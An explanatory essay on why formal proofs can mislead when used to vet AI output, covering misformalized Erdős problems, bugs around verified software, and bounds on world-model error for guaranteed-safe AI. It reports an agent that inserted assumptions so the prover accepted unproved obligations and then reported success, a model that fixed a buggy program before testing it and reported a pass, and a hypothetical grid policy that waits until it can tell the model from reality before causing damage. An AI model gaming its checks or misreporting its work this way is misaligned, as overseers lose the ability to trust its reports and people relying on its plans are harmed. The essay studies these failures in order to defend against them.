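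Two of the nine had needed correction. Problems 125 and 741(i) ask about the "density" of a set of whole numbers, which is roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. To find it, you calculate the share among the numbers up to $N$ and let $N$ grow. For some sets this share keeps rising and falling without approaching a single value, so mathematicians also define an upper and a lower density, the highest and lowest levels that the share keeps approaching. The Lean statements used the ordinary density, which exists only if the share approaches a single value. After AlphaProof Nexus had resolved both problems under that reading, people changed "density" to "lower density" in Problem 125 and "upper density" in Problem 741(i). The system then solved the corrected versions as well.

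A similar thing happened with a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, which asks whether two classes of functions are the same. AlphaProof Nexus solved it for functions whose values are real numbers, but Green then told the team that he had meant complex numbers. The system couldn't solve that version immediately. A numerical search found a possible counterexample, and the system then proved that it worked.

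Even the final count of nine depends on interpretation. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine statements belong to seven problems, and that AlphaProof Nexus unambiguously resolved four of those problems. For Problem 741, one of the others, the lower-density reading of part (i) is still open. For Problem 138, the system proved only a variant, though Erdős posed that variant too.

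Proofs in ordinary language show a much larger effect. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave 700 open Erdős problems to an AI system called Aletheia. Human graders reached a definite verdict on 200 of its most promising solutions. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the correct ones answered the problem Erdős had intended. The other 50, or 79% of the correct solutions, answered a different reading of the problem, often a trivial one.

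A proof checker would have caught the 137 flawed solutions but could have accepted formal versions of the other 50. Joseph Myers made a similar point about this experiment in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026). He thought that having AIs formalize their work would help separate flawed solutions from correct ones, but would help less in deciding whether the AIs had proved anything interesting.

The 79% figure is probably too high for carefully written Lean statements. Feng and colleagues had not told Aletheia about the definitions on Bloom's website, so it often picked the wrong meaning of a technical term. A Lean statement specifies which meaning applies, but that meaning may be the wrong one, and some of the faults came from the website or from Erdős himself.

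### Why faulty statements are solved more often

Even if only a few per cent of statements are faulty, a larger share of the solved ones may be, because provers solve some kinds of faulty statement much more often than sound ones. An example with simplified numbers illustrates this.

Suppose that 3% of the statements in a collection are faulty, and that an AI solves half of the faulty ones but only 2.5% of the sound ones. The share of its solutions that come from faulty statements is then

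$$\frac{0.03 \times 0.5}{0.03 \times 0.5 + 0.97 \times 0.025} \approx 38\%.$$

Suppose 3% of a collection of 10,000 statements are faulty, and an AI solves half of the faulty statements and 2.5% of the sound ones. It would then solve 150 of the 300 faulty statements and about 243 of the 9,700 sound ones. The 3% matches the share of weakened statements in the audit, and 2.5% is about the rate at which AlphaProof Nexus solved Erdős problems. The assumption that the AI solves half of the faulty statements is a guess.

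The result depends heavily on how hard the sound problems are. The next table keeps the other two numbers the same.

| Sound statements that the AI solves | Share of its solutions that come from faulty statements |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% |
| 2.5% | 38% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 30% | 5% |

A better prover therefore produces a smaller share of misleading solutions on the same collection of problems. But people tend to give better provers harder problems, which raises the share again. On a collection so hard that the AI solves only one sound problem in a thousand, nearly every success comes from a faulty statement.

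This can happen without the AI trying to cheat. The calculation uses only how often the AI succeeds on each kind of statement, so an honest prover that tries equally hard on every problem would get the same result. It usually cannot tell that a statement is faulty, because it receives only the formula, not the writer's intention. As with the optimizer's curse, selection alone can cause the problem, though an actor that deliberately looked for faulty statements would do more damage.

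Firsching and colleagues report a similar pattern. They regularly run AlphaProof, an earlier Google DeepMind prover, on the whole collection, and people who inspect its proofs and disproofs mostly find misformalizations.

### Ways to check a statement

An expert can check the formal statement by reading it. This is much easier than reading the proof, because a statement may take up five lines and its proof thousands. Every contribution to Formal Conjectures needs approval from people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics, and specialists in formalization audited the initial set before its release in May 2025. The later audit still found 14 mismatches in 100 statements, so careful review reduces faults but leaves quite a few.

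Reviewers can also miss a fault that the text alone doesn't reveal. Feng and colleagues report that Aletheia produced a correct and fairly substantial solution to Problem 75. Bloom's website had copied the problem accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but the team learned only after consulting outside experts that Erdős's own wording was flawed.

Another check is to prove simple facts that should follow from a definition. For example, proving that the even numbers have density one half tests a definition of density. Trying to prove that $3x + 1$ satisfies the definition of "all coefficients are odd" would have quickly revealed the mistake described earlier. More than a third of the statements in Formal Conjectures are tests and basic facts of this kind. They are good at exposing strange behaviour at zero and in other edge cases. But they test definitions one at a time, and a theorem that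 uses correct definitions can still be missing a condition.

AlphaProof Nexus was given 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which Gemini had translated into Lean. Before attempting each one, it had to prove that the formal definition gave the right first few terms of the sequence. It then proved 44 conjectures that passed a human review. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, later gave the same statements to general-purpose models without reviewing them again, and the best model resolved 147. A second proof checker rejected that model's solutions to five conjectures because of an unusual defect in their Lean statements. Adamczewski thinks it likely that some other statements in the set are misformalized, and that such statements are easier to resolve.

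People can also ask a prover to try to prove both the statement and its negation. If it quickly disproves a conjecture that experts believe, or proves one that they have failed to prove for decades, there may be a fault. This method can find faults at any level, including in the source.

However, the method is becoming less informative as provers improve. Adamczewski and Bloom's test consists of 68 Erdős conjectures that were still open in August 2026, all of which Bloom considered hard and interesting. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of its problems as solved. A sudden proof of a famous conjecture used to be good evidence of a mistake in the formal statement, but now the conjecture may really have been proved. The method also helps little when a faulty statement is as hard as the intended one, as half of those in the audit were.

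A fourth option is to have two people formalize the same problem separately and compare the results. Lean can check a proof that the two versions are equivalent. But any two true statements are logically equivalent, so once somebody has proved both, a proof of equivalence is no evidence that they mean the same thing. Comparing the definitions is more useful, as is looking for a proof of equivalence that does not first solve the problem. Comparing two versions would also have failed for Problem 124 if both people had worked from Erdős's 1997 version.

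It helps if someone other than the prover writes the formal statement before anyone has a proof. Otherwise, the prover may adjust the statement, even unintentionally, until the proof works. The Formal Conjectures collection has supplied such statements for several major results. After an AI-assisted counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture appeared in July 2026, a Lean proof confirmed it against a statement already in the collection. OpenAI also used the collection's existing statement when it proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time.

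### Precautions in FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom combined several of these methods. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures himself, and he probably knows the history of the problems as well as anyone. The Lean statements of 50 came from Formal Conjectures. When that collection had several versions of a problem, Bloom picked the one that represented it best. Software translated the other 18, and he reviewed each one. When Erdős's wording could mean several different questions, Bloom chose the one that best captured the spirit of the problem, which was usually the hardest.

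A system can pass by proving a conjecture or by disproving it, and Comparator checks the proof. One problem, Hadwiger–Nelson, needed special treatment because its answer is a number. The task is to find the fewest colours you need to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the test contains a separate conjecture for each.

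Splitting the problem up prevents a trick that open-ended answers allow, in which the solver changes the question by choosing what kind of number to answer with. Firsching and colleagues give the example of asking for the value of 1 / 2 * 2 in Lean. The fraction 1 is correct, because Lean then calculates in fractions. The natural number 0 is also correct, because Lean then calculates in natural numbers, where 1 / 2 rounds down to 0. Formal Conjectures now requires the author to state in advance what kind of number the answer must be.

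In the official run, the best of five models, GPT-6 Astra, resolved two of the 68 conjectures. Further attempts with larger budgets brought its total to five, and Bloom wrote an informal account of each solution for his website. These accounts provide another check on the meaning, since an expert who has followed the argument is well placed to notice if it relies on a loophole. This took a lot of expert attention for a small set of statements in a field that Bloom knows well, and it would be hard to do for thousands.

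### How long the faults lasted

Mathematicians found some of these faults quickly once an AI had exploited them. Bloom identified the two versions of Problem 124 within about three hours of the first forum message, though the fault had been in print unnoticed for 28 years, since 1997. Other cases took longer, even after a solution existed. Feng and colleagues found that their slowest step was working out whether each correct solution was new and answered the intended question.

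The discoveries were quick because solving an Erdős problem is news, which made experts suspicious enough to ask immediately whether the statement was right. Nobody would react that way to a proof that tomorrow's electricity schedule is safe, because the operator expects the AI to produce one every day. A faulty specification would make those proofs easier to find, so the system would seem to be working well.

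Mathematicians could also find out what a problem was supposed to mean. Green could say that he had meant complex numbers, and Bloom could look up the 1996 paper. A safety specification for a power grid may have dozens of authors who never discussed the case the AI has found and might have disagreed about it. Finding the mismatch late also did the mathematicians little harm, but a power company cannot undo a schedule it has already carried out.

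## Finding what a proof about software leaves out

Engineers were proving programs correct long before AI could write the proofs, so software has a longer record of what can go wrong after a proof succeeds than the Erdős problems do. Software is also closer to the plans that a gate would have to judge, because a proof about a program is only useful if it holds for the real machine that runs the program. However, engineers understand that machine much better than they understand a power grid.

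### A compiler with a verified core

A compiler translates the source code people write into instructions for a processor. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves the program's meaning. In 2011 the proof did not cover the front end, which reads the source code. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert alongside mainstream compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*.

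The tool Csmith generates random C programs that each have exactly one correct meaning. Its developers translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. When one output differed from the rest, the compiler that produced it was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

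The six silent mistranslations found in CompCert all came from its unverified front end. In one, the compiled program evaluated the test "−1 is less than or equal to 1" as false.

Two other bugs involved an instruction for PowerPC chips that has room for only a 16-bit number. CompCert tried to store −44,432 there, although a signed 16-bit number cannot go below −32,768. The proof relied on a mathematical description of the chip's instructions that left out this limit, on the assumption that the next program in the chain would reject numbers outside that range. That program did reject them, so the bugs did little harm. But they show that a proof can rest on an incomplete model, even of a processor that people designed.

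Csmith mainly targets the "middle end" of a compiler, which rewrites programs to make them faster. It found no middle-end bugs in CompCert, though it found some in every other compiler. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Yang and colleagues could find no mistranslations, after about six years of processor time. CompCert's main developer had by then extended the proof to cover more of the front end, partly in response to their reports.

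### Sixteen bugs around three proofs

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. They spent more than eight months reading and testing the code, and found 16 bugs.

None of the bugs was in the protocols, the rules that keep the computers in agreement. The proofs covered the protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right. Bug reports for four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs from a single year, although those systems were much larger and had many more users to notice problems.

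Eleven of the 16 bugs involved the "shim layer", a thin layer of code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Verdi, for example, erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. A user of Verdi could also insert extra commands into a request by including line breaks. Another bug, in code generated from the verified program, crashed a server because the proof did not cover how much memory the code would use.

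Three bugs were in the verification tools. IronFleet's build script read only the first message in the verifier's report, so if the prover crashed, the script missed the crash message and accepted any program. The prover did crash, because IronFleet's developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries. As with DeepSeek's lost theorems, the prover had not checked anything, so it had not accepted anything false.

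The remaining two bugs were in specifications. A test in Chapar could never fail, because it checked a condition the program had already established. IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once, although the program ensured this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that protection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. If the requests were payments, the altered program could charge a customer twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because they had a different understanding of the property they had proved.

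Fonseca and colleagues attribute the clean record of the verified parts to redundancy. A verified part can violate a property that the proof was supposed to establish only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the verifier has a gap in the same place. If, for example, there is a 5% chance that the specification omits some requirement and a 5% chance that the programmer gets that requirement wrong, the chance of both is 0.25%.

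But this multiplication assumes that the two mistakes are independent. An agent that looks for gaps and writes its program to fit them needs only a gap to exist, so the risk goes back up to 5%. The seven-line change to IronFleet demonstrates this on a small scale, since Fonseca and colleagues designed it to fit an omission they had already found. Much of the protection that proof gives against honest programmers' mistakes may therefore disappear against the kind of agent in Turner's argument.

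### What a weekend of testing found in lean-zip

In early 2026 Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had Claude, a general-purpose AI, convert the compression library zlib into Lean and prove properties of the result, with little human guidance. Leonardo de Moura described the experiment in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). The main theorem is that

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d, \ell)) = d$$

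for every compression level $\ell$ and all data $d$ shorter than $2^{30}$ bytes, or one gibibyte. Claude chose the size limit because it was enough to complete the proof. De Moura thought a human engineer would probably have removed it.

This is a strong theorem, but it covers only data that the library, lean-zip, compressed itself. It doesn't cover a malicious file downloaded from the internet. On its own, the theorem would also hold for a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged, although lean-zip comes with other theorems about the compression format.

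*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Kiran Gopinathan then tested the library. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent had a weekend to attack the code, mostly by fuzzing, or running a program on many automatically varied inputs. In about 19 hours it made 105 million runs and found two serious faults.

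One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime asked for $24 + n$ bytes of memory. On a 64-bit computer, numbers wrap round to zero after $2^{64} - 1$, so a request for the largest possible $n$ gave

$$24 + (2^{64} - 1) \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}.$$

The runtime reserved about 23 bytes and then let the program read far more data into them, overwriting whatever was stored next. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this if it listed an absurdly large size for its contents. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 until its developers released a fix on 14 April 2026. They also added checks so that similar overflows would crash the program instead of corrupting memory.

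The other fault was in the code that opens ZIP archives, for which lean-zip had no theorems. That code tried to reserve as much memory as the size stated in the file, without checking it, so a tiny file could crash the program. The ordinary unzip tool first compares the stated size with the size of the file.

The agent found no memory errors in the verified code itself. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the theorems prevented such errors, because Lean's type system rules out many of them even in programs without theorems. The tools in this test also mainly detect crashes and memory faults, and would often miss a wrong answer.

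### A coding agent with a prover as its judge

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, a larger experiment, Philipp (2026) had coding agents write security software in SPARK, with a prover to work against from the beginning. SPARK is a subset of the programming language Ada for programs that must be highly reliable. Its verifier, GNATprove, turns a program and its stated requirements into "proof obligations", small statements that must all hold.

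The agent received a published standard, such as the one for a secure connection, and worked in a loop:

1. It wrote tests, and then the requirements for each part of the program.
2. It wrote the program, with notes to help the prover.
3. It ran the tests and GNATprove.
4. It classified each failure, for example as a real bug or a requirement that was too weak, then made a repair and tried again.

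Philipp gave general direction and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs. The agents were first OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and later Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with no visible difference in quality. The finished collection includes one data structure whose code a person wrote. It has about 78,000 lines and 49,280 proof obligations, all proved.

Three modules together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in AI fees. For one of them, an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM, Philipp compares six hours of supervision with the six weeks a junior developer had needed for a similar program and proof. That is about a fortieth of the time, or a twentieth if it includes reviewing code and preparing the agent's instructions. Philipp points out that this is a single comparison, but there is little doubt that using the agent saved time.

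The proofs varied a lot in what they established. For a few components, including common hash functions and the AES cipher, GNATprove showed that the program computes the right function. For most of the others, including all the newer encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers, it showed only that the program will not fail while running, for instance by reading outside an array, so the program could still compute the wrong thing.

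FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, and the agent's encoder always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. The encoder still passed every proof obligation. It also passed the official test vectors for the smallest size, which are sample inputs with known outputs, but the vectors for larger sizes exposed the mistake.

The agent also swapped two fields in the formula for the keys that protect an SSH connection, a common way of logging in to another computer. The standard requires

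$$\text{HASH}(K \parallel H \parallel X \parallel \text{session id}),$$

where $\parallel$ means joining pieces of data end to end, but the agent put $X$ before $H$. Every proof went through, and the opening exchange with OpenSSH, an independently written program, appeared to work. OpenSSH then could not exchange the first encrypted message with it. If the agent had written both ends of the connection, they might have agreed on the same wrong keys.

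Proofs that a program computes the right output also don't cover how long the program takes to run, and an attacker can sometimes work out a secret key from small differences in timing. Philipp had to add separate timing tests, which sample the program's behaviour and do not prove anything about it.

### When the agent chooses what to prove

De Moura argued that an AI can fit its program to any fixed set of tests, but that "a proof cannot be gamed", because it covers every input. He is right if the agent can't change the program or the statement being proved, but Philipp's agent could change both.

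On its first attempt at ML-KEM, another encryption scheme, the agent failed to prove some obligations. It inserted commands that made GNATprove assume the missing facts, and reported success. Philipp noticed this in review and added a rule against it. The agent later achieved much the same result by marking many pieces of code as outside the proof. Philipp could not ban that, because some code, such as network handling, has to be outside. Preventing misuse therefore depends on the agent's instructions and on a person reading the result.

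Comparator would catch the Lean equivalent of the assumed facts, because it rejects any axiom not on its list. It would catch the excluded code only if the trusted statement covered the whole program, and somebody would have to write that statement.

An AI can also prove something about a program other than the one it was given. When asked to verify complicated code, it may write a simpler version and prove that correct, even though any bugs were probably in the complicated parts. People once gave an early version of Google's Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked it to test the program. Gemini corrected the fault, ran the test on the corrected version and reported a pass.

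Rewriting a program isn't always a trick. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a Lean program that unpacks files in the Zstandard compression format. Language models took about 20 minutes, and a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription, to prove that its decoding tables were well formed. (When people verified the operating-system kernel seL4 by hand, the proofs took about ten times as much work as designing and writing the kernel.) The models had to change the table-building code because its style made proofs difficult. That was harmless, because the program's author kept the changed version.

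Translating a program for a proof is more of a problem when the original program stays in use. If a company runs a Python program and an AI proves a theorem about a Lean translation, somebody has to show that the two behave alike. Engineers usually run both on many inputs and compare the results, so the guarantee again depends on testing. An AI might also prove the translation faithful by assuming that the Python program always finishes, but that proof would be nearly useless if the program sometimes gets stuck.

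The Zstandard theorem applies only when the function succeeds in building a table, so a function that always reported failure would satisfy it, much as the empty list satisfied "the output is in order". The author's ordinary tests, which use three sample tables from the format's official description, close this small loophole.

Such loopholes seem common when an AI writes the specification. *SWE-Proof* (2026) measured whether language models could resolve real-world software issues with machine-checked proofs. Only 56% of the specifications that models wrote survived an adversarial audit. Most of those that failed constrained only part of the required behaviour. Tests were also unreliable, since about a quarter of the repairs that passed every hidden test were still flawed.

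### Where the faults were

Specifications and proofs can contain errors too. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, reported 13 vulnerabilities in two partly verified cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs, and included a wrong constant, a missing step in an algorithm and a false proof about how the program stores data. Cryspen, which develops libcrux, had said in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, a response to earlier bug reports, that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code.

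The table sorts the main cases by what was at fault.

| What was at fault | Cases | What exposed them |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong specification | Chapar's test that could never fail; the FrodoKEM encoder | Code review; official test vectors |
| Missing specification | IronFleet's repeated requests; lean-zip's archive code; the swapped SSH fields | A deliberate change to the program; fuzzing; a connection to OpenSSH |
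| False assumption about the trusted base | CompCert's front end and PowerPC model; 11 shim-layer bugs and 3 tool bugs; Lean's runtime; nine vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs | Random testing, fuzzing, code review and audits |
| Fault inside the proved part | Four vulnerabilities in specifications and proofs | An outside audit |

Some cases fit more than one row. Philipp calls the FrodoKEM encoder a wrong specification, but one could also say nobody had specified what the encoder should compute. One of Kobeissi's four vulnerabilities was a wrong specification of multiplication that other proofs had taken as an axiom.

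CompCert, the three distributed systems and lean-zip have no entries in the last row, although people tested all of them hard. Where a proof covers a program and states the right property, it seems to work about as well as its supporters claim. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three distributed systems and was the only one with no shim-layer bugs, so extending the proof probably removes faults rather than just moving them elsewhere.

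Programmers and coding agents made most of the errors in the table by accident, and testers found them, often with random inputs. Hardly any came from an agent searching for a program that would pass the proof and still misbehave, so the table doesn't show what a capable actor could do.

The few deliberate attempts on record succeeded. Fonseca and colleagues needed seven lines to get past IronFleet's specification. In *Verification Facade* (2026), Kobeissi built five insecure programs that passed functional tests and drew no warnings from a verification pipeline. Philipp's agent got around the prover in two ways without being asked. People are less likely to publish attempts that fail, so these cases do not give a success rate. They do fit Turner's expectation that an actor will look for whatever its grader omits.

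### Breaking a program on purpose

Defenders can search for the same gaps. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables small pieces of a verified program at random and runs the verifier again. If the program still passes, the specification may not require what the disabled piece did. They ran the tool on three functions in IronFleet, and it found ways to switch off the protection against repeated requests after an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts. An AI system could easily run a search of that size on every new specification.

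The method can only remove what the program already does, so it can't reveal a danger that neither the program nor the specification deals with. An attacker can also run the tool, which is a reason to run it before an untrusted agent sees the specification.

Independent versions of the same program help find omissions that the specification and the program share. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, which is a better record of independence than Lean's kernels have. Philipp suggests having separate agents write programs and tests from the same standard, now that doing so is cheap. He also wants standards bodies to publish formal specifications alongside their ordinary text, so that agents don't have to write their own. A mistake in a published specification would affect everyone who used it, but many more people would have a reason to look for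 it.

All these checks are easier for SSH than for most of the plans that a gate would have to judge. SSH has an official standard, and connecting to OpenSSH, an existing implementation, revealed that the keys were wrong. A new schedule for a power grid has no second implementation to test against, so the first independent check of its specification may come when the schedule is run on the grid.

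## Measuring how far the world model may be wrong

Even if the specification is right and the kernel has no bugs, a power grid may behave differently from the model in the proof. But people can in principle estimate the size of the model's error and add it to the proved risk.

### From modelled risk to real risk

Take a fixed policy $\pi$. Running it produces a trajectory, the whole sequence of states and actions from start to finish. Let $P_\pi$ be the real probabilities of the possible trajectories and $Q_\pi$ the probabilities in the model. The total variation distance is their largest disagreement about any set $A$ of trajectories:

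$$d(P_\pi, Q_\pi) = \sup_A \big|P_\pi(A) - Q_\pi(A)\big|.$$

Let $H$ be the set of trajectories that count as harmful. $H$ is one of the sets $A$, so the two probabilities of $H$ can't differ by more than $d$, and therefore

$$P_\pi(H) \le Q_\pi(H) + d(P_\pi, Q_\pi).$$

In his 2022 exchange with Erik Jenner, davidad guessed that a 1% distance could add at most a 1% chance of failure from a mismatch between model and reality. He wasn't sure of the exact theorem, but for a fixed policy his guess follows from the inequality above. He took this as good news because it means the model doesn't have to be extremely accurate.

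How much error in the world model is acceptable depends on the specification. The sample specification for Safeguarded AI allows less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm. If a proof establishes a risk of 0.01% and the distance between the world model and reality is 1%, the guarantee is only that real-world risk is at most 1.01%, about a hundred times the limit. To stay within the limit, the distance has to be below 0.01%.

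### A policy that waits until it can tell

A small invented example shows how a policy could do what Jenner feared, behaving well in the model and doing its damage in reality.

Suppose a grid controller checks once a minute whether the grid's frequency is above 50 hertz. In the model, each reading has an independent 50% chance of being above 50, but in reality 51% of readings are. The controller's policy runs the grid perfectly while it counts the high readings. After a set period, it wrecks the grid if the count passes a threshold that it would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing in the model. The proved risk is therefore 0.01%.

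| Time spent counting | Distance over that time | Chance that the best observer identifies the source | Proved risk | Real risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 8% | 54% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 10,000 minutes (about a week) | 68% | 84% | 0.01% | 4.3% |
| 40,000 minutes (about four weeks) | 95% | 98% | 0.01% | 61% |

The middle column uses a theorem from *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017). Someone tosses a fair coin to choose between two systems, and an observer has to guess from one trajectory which system produced it. The best possible observer is right with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 d$, where $d$ is the total variation distance between the systems. This distance therefore measures exactly the ability that Jenner feared. At a distance of 1%, even the best observer is right only 50.5% of the time.

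In this example, the distance is exactly 1% for a single minute, but a modeller who reported that figure for the whole month would be badly wrong.

A policy may not need to wait to find out whether it is in the model or on the real grid. Suppose a certain control message has no effect in the model but triggers a reply on the real grid. Ordinary schedules never send the message, so this error doesn't affect their distance from reality. A policy that sends it finds out immediately, and its distance is close to 100%.

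davidad's inequality and Jenner's objection are therefore both correct. The inequality needs the distance under the policy that actually runs, and the search picks that policy after people have fixed the model. Measurements made under yesterday's policies may not apply to it. A guarantee that covers whatever the search returns needs the worst case,

$$\sup_{\pi \in \Pi}\, d(P_\pi, Q_\pi),$$

where $\Pi$ contains every policy the search could return. An average won't do. If 9,900 out of 10,000 policies have a distance of zero and the other 100 have a distance of 100%, the average is a reassuring 1%, and an agent looking for a mismatch will choose one of the 100.

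The worst case is somewhat stricter than safety requires, because only errors about harm matter. Defenders of davidad's approach point out that a model can be wrong about many things irrelevant to the specification. Such errors are harmless if the policy ignores those things. But the difference between 50% and 51% in the example was harmless only until a policy made its behaviour depend on it, so it is hard to say in advance which details a model can safely get wrong.

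### How small errors add up

One way to cover all policies at once is to bound the model's error at each step. Suppose that for every state and every action, the model's probabilities for the next state are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the real ones. The model and reality can then be paired so that they take the same next step with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. They take the same $k$ steps in a row with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, and so

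$$d(P_\pi, Q_\pi) \le 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k \le k\varepsilon.$$

Bian and Abate prove the first bound for systems that involve no choices, and they show that it can't be improved in general. They add that it extends to systems with choices if the condition holds for every choice. For a per-step error of 0.01%, the numbers are:

| Steps | Simple bound, $k\varepsilon$ | Tighter bound, $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$ |
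|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% |
| 100,000 | no information | 99.995% |

By 10,000 steps, the simple bound has reached 100%, so it rules nothing out. At one step per second, that takes less than three hours.

The definition of a small error matters too. Bian and Abate discuss a more direct definition from the literature under which the error can grow to 100% in two steps, however small $\varepsilon$ is, even though that definition looks about as demanding as theirs.

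A plan can be safe even when the bound is empty. In the frequency example, 100 steps with an error of 1% each give a tighter bound of 63%, but the real distance was 8%. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) describes a similar problem for systems that change in continuous time. Its bound approaches 100% exponentially fast, though the true difference is usually much smaller. This happens because the calculation applies the largest possible error throughout, even to runs that have already ended and can't add any more error.

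*A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) improves the bound by counting only the steps that the system is expected to take before it finishes. If a task may last 10,000 steps but takes 50 on average in the model, an error of 0.01% per step adds at most 0.5% to the risk. This helps with short tasks, but not with systems that run indefinitely, such as a grid controller.

It also takes a long time to establish a tiny $\varepsilon$ from observation alone. Suppose an operator wants errors in the model to add less than 0.01% to the risk over a day, with one step per second. The per-step error must then be below about 1.2 in a billion. Someone who sees no surprise in $n$ independent trials can be 95% confident that the probability of one is below about $3/n$. Reaching that bound for a single situation would take about 2.6 billion trials, or 82 years at one per second. Engineers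 also rely on physics, which lets them apply what they learn in one situation to many others, but then the guarantee depends on that physics being complete enough.

### Proving safety for a set of models

davidad's other answer to Jenner was to use a credal set, which contains every model that people are not willing to rule out. As in the guaranteed-safe designs, the proof has to hold for all of them. If the highest modelled risk in the set $C$ is $\delta$, then

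$$P_\pi(H) \le \delta + \min_{m \in C} d(P_\pi, Q^m_\pi).$$

The extra term is now the distance to the nearest model in the set, which is zero if the set contains reality. The safe quantity is again the worst case over policies.

In the frequency example, the modellers could say that the chance of a high reading is between 45% and 55%, without having to foresee that a policy might exploit this number. That range includes the true value of 51%. The policy that counts for four weeks now fails the check, because its risk under the 51% model is 61%.

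The drawback is that the policy must also be safe under models that are wrong. Suppose a plan depends on 100 parts, any one of which causes an accident if it fails, and engineers know only that each part's chance of failing is between 0.01% and 0.1%. If the parts fail independently, the true risk of an accident may be as low as 1%, but the proof has to use the upper figure and can guarantee only that the risk is at most about 9.5%. An operator may have to buy better parts or reject the plan, even if the existing parts were already safe enough.

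A credal set also can't help with something that all its models leave out. If every model assumes that the control message has no effect, then even the nearest model is still far from what happens under a policy that sends the message.

Sceptics of davidad's programme doubt that caution helps much, because most of the difficulty is in predicting the world at all. One gives the example of code that may exploit an unknown security flaw. A cautious model that can't distinguish such code from safe code has to treat all code as dangerous, so nobody could run any program. Distinguishing the two may take nearly as much intelligence as the AI has. This objection seems right for general-purpose work, but it is less of a problem for a job such as scheduling power stations, where the useful plans are fairly ordinary and a crude model may already be enough to approve most of them.

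### Can anyone model a virus?

In a 2024 essay, Andrew Dickson argued that supporters of guaranteed safety were severely underestimating the modelling problem. He accepted that formal verification works on software. His example was the Perseverance rover, for which engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check part of the landing system. The tool could rule out design errors, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed only about 20% of the risk to software.

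Dickson's main example was the DNA synthesizer. He argued that proving a new virus can't harm people would require simulating the virus and the human body over years. The leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes, whereas a human body has some 36 trillion cells.

Even a perfect theory of biology would need data about the body's starting condition. Google researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map took up 1.4 petabytes and still contained errors that people had to correct by hand.

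He raised a further difficulty that better science wouldn't remove. A proof describes a particular machine, and a buyer has to know that the actual machine matches that description, with no hidden wiring or manufacturing defects. Checking this could mean taking it apart.

Steve Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark were proposing to design systems so that people can verify them, not to verify arbitrary systems. Their DNA synthesizer would make only sequences that carry a digital signature from an authority, instead of predicting which sequences are harmful. It would erase its cryptographic keys if anyone tampered with it. The proof then needs a model of the machine and of the ways to attack it, but not of the human body.

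This answers the argument from biology well, because it replaces a model that is impossible to build with one that is only difficult. But the people who sign the sequences must still judge which ones are safe. They can be wrong, and an AI that designs sequences can look for ones they will misjudge.

Omohundro also denied that proving something about the future requires simulating it. Take a weight on a spring, with mass $m$, spring constant $k$, position $x$ and velocity $v$. Its motion follows $m\ddot{x} = -kx$, which implies that the energy

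$$E = \tfrac12 m v^2 + \tfrac12 k x^2$$

never changes. The weight can therefore never move further than $\sqrt{2E/k}$ from the centre, however long it swings. Unlike the step-by-step bound, this one doesn't become weaker with time.

Engineers use related functions, such as Lyapunov functions, to prove that a controlled system stays stable. Under the ARIA programme that Dalrymple founded, AI would search for such functions in systems too complicated for people to analyse by hand, and a small trusted checker would confirm them. But the proof for the spring assumes that nothing else pushes the weight. Dickson's supporters doubted that such neat simplifications exist for brains or societies, and nobody in the discussion offered one.

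### A bridge that follows every rule

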